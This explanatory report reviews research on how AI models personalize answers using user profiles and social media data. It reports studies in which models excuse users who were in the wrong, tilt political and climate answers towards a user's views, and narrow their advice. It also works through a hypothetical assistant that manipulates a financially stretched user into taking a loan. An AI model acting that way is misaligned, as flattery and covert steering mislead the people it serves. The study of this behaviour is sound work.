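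*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Dana's situation. It started from real records of social media engagement, which Meta had blended across groups of about ten users to protect their privacy. A language model then generated a personality, posts and chats to fit each record. The best system scored 53.7% across all the tasks, which included recommending posts and replying to friends as well as answering questions. Models released since August may do better.

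The rules for building these invented users give an idea of how much evidence an inference can need. To accept a lasting preference, the researchers required about 20 explicit actions, such as likes or saves, or about 100 passive ones, such as watching most of a video. A short-term interest needed only three explicit actions or six passive ones. They chose these thresholds by trial and error for this dataset, so a commercial system might use very different ones. Dana could also tell the assistant about a lasting preference directly, by typing "I run marathons", instead of leaving it to be inferred from 20 likes.

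More data didn't always help. On ordinary chatbot questions, GPT-5.5 scored 58% when given a short written summary of the user and 47% when given the user's whole history, which was about 80 times as long.

These benchmarks measure whether an answer fits a preference the researchers have recorded, but not whether a real person would have found the answer more helpful.

### Telling, asking and inferring

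To write Dana's training plan, an assistant needs to know when her race is, how far she runs each week, which days she can train and whether she has any injuries. It could get these facts in three ways.

| Route | Effort for Dana | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dana states them | Writing a few sentences and knowing which facts matter | She forgets to mention an old knee injury |
| The assistant asks | Answering four questions before she gets a plan | She misjudges her weekly distance, or gets bored and skips a question |
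| The assistant infers them from her posts | None at first, but she has to check the plan | It assumes that she is fitter than she is because she posts only her good runs |

Small errors add up when a plan depends on several inferences. If the assistant had an 85% chance of getting each fact right, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only 52% of the time:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52

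Dana might not notice the mistake until the plan had her running too far on a bad knee.

It can be tedious for users to tell an assistant about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues paid people to fill in a questionnaire that took a median of 26 minutes. But it covered personality, life events and hobbies, and a training plan requires far less information. Some preferences also last a long time. When Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Dana could probably tell the assistant once that she likes short answers, although she would have to update it about her injuries more often.

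An assistant can also infer a fact and then check it with the user. It might ask Dana whether the October marathon she posted about is the one she is training for. She can answer in a second, and checking this way catches the most damaging errors.

The same approach would be clumsy for the loan, because few people want an assistant to ask whether they are short of money. But the assistant could ask everyone who wants a short-term loan how they plan to repay it. Dana's answer would be more informative than her likes, and the assistant wouldn't have to infer anything about her beforehand.

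Social media data seems to be mostly a convenience for the training plan. It could matter more for people who wouldn't mention a fact themselves or answer a question about it. None of the experiments described here had people compare answers written with and without their real social media activity, so we don't know how large that extra benefit is.

### Curiosity and creepiness

People tend to prefer tailoring methods that leave them in control. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system 74 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer things without their input. Stated preferences and ratings of answers scored highest. Chat history, probably the closest item to a social media record, fell in the middle because people thought it was useful but felt it took away some of their control.

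People can react more strongly when a model uses their actual social media data. *Artificial Intimacy* (Jones, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) describes language models fine-tuned on individuals' own social media data. Many participants described the results as creepy, invasive and uncanny, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning a model on someone's posts is more intimate than giving an ordinary assistant a few facts about her, so Dana might react less strongly to a training plan that mentioned her last race.

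In the DeepMind trial, by contrast, people didn't find the personalized assistants significantly creepier than the generic one. Those assistants used facts that participants had supplied themselves, and had instructions not to speculate further.

Surprise may explain part of the difference. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. The researchers' software had picked about half of the 215 inferences participants rated for being sensitive, but the average comfort rating was still about 4 out of 5, and people reported far more interest than distress.

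Fourteen of the 18 were nonetheless uncomfortable with at least one inference. They rated their comfort at 1.7 on average for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected her chats to lead to it.

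Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these weren't worth the system knowing. One man who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about his family. Dana might be more uncomfortable with accurate inferences from her posts than from her chats, since she wrote the posts for friends and followers and may not expect an assistant to bring them up.

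Comfort also depended heavily on who used the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it, and 2.3 when outside services used it to take actions. The group was small and already knew AI well, so the order of these figures is more informative than their exact values.

### What users expect a model to infer

If surprise is a large part of creepiness, it helps to know what people expect AI to infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed each of 240 Americans four short comments and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from them. A model could infer one trait from each comment. Participants identified that trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

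People were best at spotting when a model could infer location, at 67% of the time, and worst for occupation, at 21%. One comment said that turning 30 was fine and that "folks respected me driving them around more", from which a model could infer that the writer was a taxi driver. People also often expected a model to infer traits that it couldn't, so their problem was mainly poor judgment about which details matter, rather than general complacency.

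Wang and colleagues then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Participants' rewrites worked 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's. Most people paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. One participant, for example, changed the taxi driver's comment to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides". Replacing a detail with something more general worked about two-thirds of the time.

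The comments were synthetic, and people may be better at spotting clues in their own posts. But they would also have years of posts to check, without being told which trait to hide. When people miss such clues, it is harder to treat their decision to post as informed consent to inference.

### What people say and what they do

Participants in the DeepMind trial reported the same depth of disclosure whichever assistant they used, but in the logs, the number of personal details they shared rose faster over the five days with the assistant that remembered earlier sessions. This finding was exploratory and the effect was small. After five days, people in all the groups were more willing to say that sharing intimate information with AI is acceptable.

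Behaviour can also be a poor guide to preferences. In *PRISM-X*, the model that people spoke to first or wrote to most was their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, when chance would be about 25%. A platform that relies on Dana's likes and views could similarly misjudge what Dana wants.

Monteiro and colleagues found that even the participants most concerned about privacy were moderately comfortable with the AI company using inferences about them. One explained that help with writing emails mattered more to him than the intrusion on his personal boundaries. He had seen some of the inferences before he said this, whereas many Muse users may have made a similar trade without ever opening the files it keeps on them.

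## How knowing the user changes the answers

Each user sees only her own answers, so she can't tell whether an assistant would have told somebody else something different. If Dana asks whether a gun law reduced deaths and gets a sceptical reply, the evidence may be weak, or the assistant may have adjusted its answer because she follows gun-rights accounts. Researchers separate these explanations by asking a model the same question several times and changing only the information it is given about the user.

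Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or mirroring a user when the facts or her interests call for something else. Tailored agreement is a narrower term for when the assistant shifts its stance or verdict towards what it believes this particular user thinks. An assistant that praises everyone's poems is sycophantic, but it isn't tailoring its answers to each user.

### When agreement is a mistake

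Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model agrees with the user. This overstates the problem, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correction or qualification.

The method first classifies the user's claim as valid, partly valid, false, unsupported, contested among experts, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. A language model acting as judge then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. If Dana says she has run four marathons, the assistant can reasonably take her word for it. But if she says a stress fracture will heal while she trains on it, a cheerful training plan that never mentions the fracture is inappropriate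 agreement, even though the assistant hasn't explicitly agreed. The judge matched the majority view of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples.

The measure ignores the opposite mistake. A model that disputed every true statement a user made would get a perfect score.

Jain and colleagues distinguish two behaviours that need different tests. In agreement sycophancy, the assistant protects the user's good opinion of herself, for example by telling Dana that she did nothing wrong in a quarrel with her sister. In perspective sycophancy, the assistant describes an issue through the user's outlook. It might explain an immigration bill to one person mainly in terms of border security and to another mainly in terms of human rights, and both versions could be entirely true. Perspective sycophancy is harder to grade because the user hasn't made a claim to check.

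An assistant with a memory or a user profile can do either even if the user hasn't said what she thinks. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, therefore counts it as sycophancy when a model changes an objective answer to suit a user's stored beliefs or inferred attributes. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates cases where the user has given an opinion from cases where the model knows only a label, such as her party. With only a label, the model has to guess her opinion from a stereotype before it can agree with her. Dana's public social media activity could supply both opinions and labels, because her posts may state what she thinks, while the accounts she follows work more like a label.

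### Why a model drifts towards its user

The usual explanation is that models are trained on human ratings. Timoneda (2026) describes the process in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Developers have a model write several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people tend to rank agreeable answers higher, the model learns to agree, and a user profile gives it specific views to agree with.

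Raters like agreement less than this explanation suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three public collections of human ratings. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. In the collection with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

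There were exceptions. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In another collection, raters from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. So the preference for agreeable answers depends a good deal on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. Training might also amplify a weak preference, but the researchers didn't train any models on these ratings to test this.

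Researchers trained a small Llama model using an AI judge, which developers now often use instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that had led AI judges to favour sycophantic answers, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each one. They didn't mention sycophancy to Opus, but its instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

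After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasized one of these values and 36.9% when it emphasized the opposite. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps. But the model also agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time after training with a neutral judge, so the chosen values explain little of its behaviour. Twenty random values had effects in both directions.

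Another possible cause is an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. People writing for gun owners use different arguments and vocabulary from people writing for gun-control campaigners. If the context describes a gun owner, the model may assign a higher probability to the first kind of wording and respond like someone talking to a gun owner. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) suggest something similar in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, arguing that a model gives more weight to words that are close to what is already in its prompt. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned to please anyone, and it is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The label-only condition designed by Fu and colleagues comes closest to a test, because a model whose answers shift after it sees only a label must be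 filling in the opinion from associations it has learned.

How a product presents the profile may also matter. Products often include an instruction to personalize the reply, which a model trained to follow instructions could treat as a request to take the user's side. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction has more influence than the information in the profile. Models also generally respond more strongly to a profile placed just before the question than to one separated from it by a long conversation.

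### Telling people they did nothing wrong

Jain and colleagues had 38 students at 11 US colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full chat history or a memory profile distilled from it, followed by ten personal dilemmas. They adapted the dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only cases in which forum users judged that the poster had. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

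| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

These are percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro went from excusing the user in 30% of its replies to roughly 75%. For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the complete conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the instruction.

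The models didn't seem to need information about the student to become more sycophantic. When the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The student's gender and politics had no significant effect, and the accuracy of the model's picture of the student's personality didn't either, in the two models where the researchers measured it.

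Much of this increase therefore probably doesn't come from the model tailoring its agreement to the user. Nearly everyone would like to hear that they behaved well, so a model can flatter Dana about her quarrel without knowing anything about her.

The participants were all students, and the researchers limited each reply to 75 words, which left little room for gentle criticism. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human graders about 82% of the time. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish for 38% of the students' histories, which the researchers had to leave out. The models are more than a year old, except for GPT 5.1, which is slightly newer. It was also the only model that neither kind of student data significantly affected.

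### Whose profile it is

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a much larger set of questions to test whether the profile has to belong to the person asking. They invented 953 users and wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one particular user. Fourteen models answered every message under 13 conditions. The table shows how the main conditions changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with giving the model no personal information.

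| What the model read before the message | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile, directly before the message | +6.97 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 |
| A long conversation that revealed a user's personality, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
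| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths and science, with no profile | −1.45 |

An increase of 6.97 points means about 70 more bad answers in every thousand. All 14 models got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was almost the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes questions, so it wasn't noticeably smaller when a mistake would do the user more harm.

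The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. With 32,000 tokens (words and parts of words) of maths and science conversation in between, the profile still added 3.87 points compared with the same conversation alone, a little over half its original effect.

The result for other users' profiles shows that adding a paragraph about a person to the context isn't enough to make models more agreeable. It is less clear whether the profile has to be the user's own. The researchers wrote each message for a particular user, so her profile would often have been relevant to it, while a stranger's usually would not. For example, a note that Dana runs marathons might make a model more likely to approve of training on an injury but not affect its answer about gun laws.

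Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed most open to it. If an assistant learned from Dana's posts that she argues with everyone who contradicts her, it might give in more often, though this experiment didn't test that.

The researchers did this work at Meta, and two of the 14 models they tested were Meta's own. They describe the experiment as a stress test with invented users. It doesn't estimate how often people get bad answers from real products, where the stored information may be sparse or wrong.

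### Taking the user's side in politics

Political framing depends much more on the information a model has about the user. In the second part of their study, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views on a four-point scale, without knowing which ones used their chat history.

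On average, the chat history made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were between a quarter and half a point closer to the student's views than when it had inferred nothing. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%. The same students judged both the guess and the explanations, so part of the link might come from students who rate everything generously.

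Timoneda tested political tailoring on a much larger scale, with 7,500 scripted conversations and six systems. In most conversations, a simulated user discussed a topic for seven messages, revealing a view on it, then asked the system a direct question and pressed twice for a clear answer. Within each topic, only the user's view varied. Some simulated users asked the question without revealing anything first.

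Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the system took no position of its own, even if it described both sides at length. The remaining answers on abortion received a score from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Refusals | Average answer to strongly conservative users | Average answer to strongly liberal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
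| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | – |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, and its answers shifted towards the user's views each time, although strongly conservative users got a compromise rather than full agreement. DeepSeek usually refused, but when it answered, it told people at each end of the political scale roughly what they already believed. Grok's answers also shifted towards the user's views, but liberal users got answers near the middle, while strongly conservative users got almost complete agreement.

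Claude instead adjusted how often it took a position. It did so in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in no more than 5% of its replies to anyone else. Those answers didn't consistently favour the user's side. Claude's average position alone would not have revealed this difference in treatment.

A system's replies could favor one side before it refused to answer. In an extra analysis, Timoneda scored the systems' replies while users were still explaining their views. By the user's last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, though it then declined to answer the question.

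### Where the systems held firm

All six systems adjusted their opinion of pineapple on pizza to match the user's. Timoneda concludes that they can tailor their answers and that their developers chose to have them hold back on politics. That restraint could instead be a side effect of training, but the pizza answers rule out a simple inability to tailor.

The systems were far more consistent when a question had a settled answer. All of them condemned Nazism, including to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave the most sceptical and the most convinced users answers that differed by no more than two-tenths of a point. Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its replies to sceptics, but its other replies mostly followed the science.

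On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus on climate change, Grok's answers averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics fully supported their view, describing the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Users who strongly accepted the evidence also got a lower average, 8.35, than users who had revealed nothing. This suggests that part of the drop for sceptics came from having had a conversation first, rather than from their doubts.

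A system's behaviour on one contested topic did not reliably predict its behaviour on another. DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the questions on abortion but about a third of those on Catalan independence. Its average answer on independence was 1.74 for people strongly opposed and 9.81 for those strongly in favour.

### From one opinion to another

A more worrying possibility for someone like Dana is that an assistant uses a signal about one issue to adjust its answer on another. Timoneda tested this by adding a question about gun control to the end of the abortion conversations, in which the users had said nothing about guns.

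Only Grok's answers followed the user's position on abortion. When strongly anti-abortion users asked whether people should have free access to guns, Grok gave a plain "Yes" in 35% of the answers in which it took a position. The share was 6 or 7% for moderately anti-abortion users, undecided users and users who had revealed nothing. Grok never gave a plain "Yes" to a user who supported abortion rights.

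The numerical scores give weaker support. Two AI judges scored the answers, and Grok's shift was statistically significant with one judge's scores but not with the other's. The second judge gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score, though they mean opposite things here, so the count of "Yes" answers is probably better evidence. But that count comes from only 46 answers to strongly anti-abortion users, about 16 of which were a plain "Yes".

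The test also made spillover unusually likely, because each system had to guess the user's overall politics and rate them numerically just before the gun question. An assistant with a written profile might be in a similar position, since a line such as "conservative" would be in its context whatever the topic. An assistant that saw only Dana's list of follows might never infer Dana's politics from it.

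### A change between two versions of Grok

Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice. When it did, it agreed with users on both sides. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones.

Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberal users but continued to accommodate conservatives. Its answers to strongly liberal users now averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged 0.83. (These figures come from a single judge, so they differ slightly from those in the table.) With every refusal counted as a neutral 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a test that reported only that average would have shown little change.

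Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this. Researchers can't repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available. Timoneda could do it only because of the saved transcripts.

X personalizes Grok with people's posts and engagement, but this experiment didn't use that feature. Timoneda accessed the systems through developers' interfaces or ran them locally, and their only information about a user came from the script, in which each user stated a position clearly and more than once. For the systems that usually refused, the averages are based on the minority of cases in which they answered. The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested, but the main results held with either judge alone.

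### Inferred politics in ChatGPT

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested the ChatGPT product itself, using three new accounts and the GPT-4o model. They gave it four opinions typical of either a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They either entered the opinions in custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves, or got ChatGPT to save them in its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

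The Republican version with custom instructions recommended securing the border when asked for three ways to improve America, while the Democratic version recommended clean energy. The same Republican version suggested church programmes and enforcing immigration laws when asked how to improve the world. Answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

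ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's support for diversity programmes after one message. It did not save the Republican persona's opposition even after 20 messages against such programmes, so the researchers had to tell it directly to remember the view.

The evidence for tailoring is suggestive but thin, because ChatGPT generally answered each version of a question only once, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. When the researchers measured how many words the answers shared, the two Republican versions overlapped slightly less with each other (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the Republican and Democratic versions did (0.24). The case for tailoring therefore rests on the researchers' reading of the content. The border and church recommendations are hard to dismiss as chance, but asking each question 50 times would provide stronger evidence.

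### Irrelevant details and narrower advice

Knowing the user can change more than whether a model agrees with them. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, memories retrieved from earlier conversations, both, or neither. Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, finances, health and a stated preference. Some profiles were invented, and others came from real Reddit posts.

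The models often used these details where they didn't belong. One man's profile included a small inheritance from a grandparent. When the researchers asked what "liquidity" means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro began with condolences. A Claude Sonnet model explained the time value of money to a struggling intern, then advised him to start saving from his pay. An assistant that had labeled Dana "financially stretched" could similarly embarrass her when she had only asked what an interest rate is.

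Profiles also narrowed the advice. For each open-ended question, the researchers collected suggestions from answers to 50 different users and identified which would be useful to each user. Over repeated attempts, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34% with one. Some people would prefer a shorter list that suits them, so this isn't always a loss. But the missing suggestions varied with attributes such as gender, age and health, and users can't see what the assistant left out.

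The irrelevant details were fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers told models to first consider whether they needed the personal information, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91 out of 100. The instruction helped less with sycophancy. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting it rose from 20 to 48, far below its score of 99.5 with no personal information.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

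In the same study, a profile cut resistance to sycophancy by more than half in 11 of the 13 models. It lowered resistance considerably more than retrieved memories did, which fits what Jain and colleagues found for most of their models. But two of the study's other results seem to contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had led to sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different user contexts. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the users got a sycophantic answer. For only 5.5%, a quarter of the users or fewer did. Whether an answer is sycophantic therefore seems to have little to do with who is asking, but the side it takes does depend on the user. When the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side.

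A model can be sycophantic toward most users and still tailor its answers a great deal, if the question largely determines whether it sides with the user and the profile determines which side that is. For example, when asked whether a fixed-rate loan is better than a variable one, a model might agree with almost any user who has a preference, and so recommend fixed rates to one person and variable rates to another.

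The same idea helps explain why Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text was enough to increase flattery, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stranger's profile had little effect. Almost everyone wants the same answer to "Was I wrong?", so the model needs no personal information to give it. Agreeing with a particular user's mistaken belief is easier with information relevant to that belief.

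The results for long, impersonal conversations are harder to reconcile. These conversations increased agreement in three of the models that Jain and colleagues tested, but slightly reduced it on average across the 14 models in the Meta study. The material may explain some of the difference, since one team used general questions and writing tasks and the other used maths, science and coding. The teams also tested different models and defined sycophancy differently.

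Those differences also make it unwise to compare the sizes of the effects directly. The 45-point increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from ten dilemmas in which the user was always in the wrong, while the 6.97-point increase is an average over thousands of messages and 14 models. Finding no significant change for GPT 5.1 among 38 students doesn't rule out a small one.

### From written profiles to real accounts

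None of these experiments tested a deployed assistant with access to a real person's social media account. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used a real product with invented opinions. Jain and colleagues used real people's chats, but not their posts, and built the memory profiles themselves. Wang and colleagues started partly from real Reddit posts, but kept only people for whom they could fill in all ten attributes. Dana's footprint would leave many of those attributes blank.

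The effect on Dana could be smaller than in the experiments, because her likes are a vaguer signal and an assistant may not retrieve them when she asks about a gun law. But if a system has already turned her likes into a confident written profile and placed it just before her question, her situation would be much closer to the conditions that produced the largest effects.

An incorrect profile could also bias the answers she gets. The models that changed sides when Wang and colleagues reversed a preference could not verify which version was true. If Dana follows gun-rights accounts because she reports on them for a local paper, an assistant might slant its summary of the evidence towards views she doesn't hold.

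The students' ratings would not have identified this as tailoring, because they measured how close an explanation came to a student's real views. A slant towards views the student didn't hold would have looked like a failure to mirror her, or even like healthy disagreement. This may partly explain why the students rated the two versions of an explanation differently about half the time, even though the average rating hardly changed.

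## When tailoring becomes manipulation

An assistant can change its answer to suit Dana without manipulating her, and philosophers disagree about where the line falls. Her loan question is a useful test. Suppose she wants to borrow $400 for two weeks at a fee of $60, and her user profile contains the words "financially stretched". The assistant might give her any of these answers:

- **A plain answer.** It states the fee, explains that she would pay it again each time she extended the loan, asks how she plans to repay, and mentions cheaper ways to borrow. Anyone who asked would get the same reply.
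- **A warning.** It contains the same facts, but because of her profile it opens with the danger of extending the loan and adds the number of a free debt-advice line. It doesn't mention the profile.
- **A sales pitch.** The company running the assistant earns a commission on loans. Because of her profile, the answer opens with how quickly the money would arrive and how relieved people feel once they have paid an overdue bill. The fee comes in the last line. Every sentence is true.

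### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons she can examine, and from coercion, which openly takes away her other options.

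The sales pitch fits this definition. Dana can see that the assistant is recommending a loan, but not that it chose its opening because she liked posts from a debt-advice charity. Susser and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which banks aim advertisements for high-interest loans at people who are desperate for money.

The warning is equally hidden, so whether it is manipulative depends on whether it exploits a weakness. Susser and colleagues draw this distinction for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. They are less troubled by a nudge that tries to correct a weakness than by one that exploits it. A warning that gets Dana to look at a cost she might have skipped seems to be trying to correct a weakness. If it exaggerated the danger to frighten her, it would be exploiting one, even if the loan was a bad idea. Susser and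 colleagues argue that manipulating someone for her own good still harms her, because she no longer understands why she chose as she did, but they accept that a large enough benefit could justify that harm.

This is relevant to Muse's notes about which prompts work on a user. Muse's late-night nudges might only ever get her to book a dentist's appointment, and the influence may not count as hidden if she knows where to find the notes.

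The main objection to this definition is that some manipulation is obvious to its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. Most people would call an assistant manipulative if it told Dana every evening that she was letting her family down by not borrowing, even though it hid nothing from her.

### Bypassing reason

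Another common idea, that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, covers very little if taken literally. It would apply to subliminal advertising if that worked the way people imagine, but not to the sales pitch, because Dana reads it and thinks about it before she decides.

A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, which is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. It would also include Dana's warning if it worked at least partly by making her anxious, even if her anxiety was in proportion to the risk.

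Some philosophers now say that manipulation interferes with reasoning instead of avoiding it. Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia quotes, describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for acting. This definition fits the loan answers better. The fee is probably Dana's best reason to refuse. The pitch puts it where she is least likely to give it much weight, while the warning puts it first.

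It is less clear which reasons count. If Dana needs $400 to repair the car she drives to work, borrowing today might be sensible, and a well-meant warning could talk her out of it. The assistant would know she is short of money but not why she needs the loan.

### Definitions for AI systems

These definitions mostly assume that someone intends the influence, and it is hard to say what that means for a language model. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, divide the problem into four parts:

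- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way increased the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it is planning to bring the influence about, and doesn't just do so by chance. This implies nothing about whether it has a mind, and its designers remain responsible.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
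- **Harm:** on one reading, she ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these into a single definition, because each part is difficult to apply. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, and researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Judging harm means deciding what Dana would have done without the assistant and whether that would have been better. But a definition that left out harm and counted all intentional influence would include a maths tutor that orders exercises to help pupils learn.

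*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that intention can be attributed to an AI system through its designers' aims, the product's purpose or effects that people could have foreseen. This approach is most useful when nobody planned the pitch. If the company uses the system prompt to instruct the model to sell loans, the company clearly intends the sale. But a model trained to maximize commissions might learn, without being told, that people short of money accept more loans when the fee comes last. The customer would read the same words in both cases, and the test of foreseeable effects would cover the second.

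| Test | Plain answer | Warning | Sales pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Passes | Hidden, but manipulative only if it exploits her worry | Manipulative |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Any influence that isn't rational | Probably passes | Manipulative if it works partly through anxiety | Manipulative |
| Interfering with her response to reasons | Passes | Passes if it is fair about the risk | Manipulative |
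| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Nothing clearly present | Covert, but probably harmless | Covert and probably harmful; incentive and intent depend on how the company built the assistant |

A reasonable working definition of manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning instead of informing it. Under this definition, the pitch is manipulative and a fair warning is acceptable. The definition doesn't settle whether the assistant should have inferred Dana's money troubles at all.

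### Flattery without a purpose

Sycophancy and manipulation overlap, but either can occur without the other. An assistant might praise Dana's badly designed training plan only because its training made praise more likely. Nobody gains from this, and the assistant isn't steering her towards anything. Another assistant might tell her that her spending is irresponsible and then recommend a loan to consolidate her debts. It has disagreed with her, but it could still be exploiting her worry.

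Tailoring and manipulation overlap when an assistant agrees with a user for some further purpose. If a user named Dana says that a loan will solve her problems, an assistant that earns commission on the loan could sell it to her by agreeing.

Even the praise for Dana's training plan looks more like manipulation under the approach of Carroll and colleagues, which considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm. If the developer trained the assistant on users' approval, the assistant had an incentive to flatter Dana. She doesn't know about that incentive, and she may injure herself following the plan. Of the four criteria, only intent is missing, or at least very hard to establish.

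### What agreeable answers do to people

Flattery can do harm without any purpose behind it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, in which chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and preferred them.

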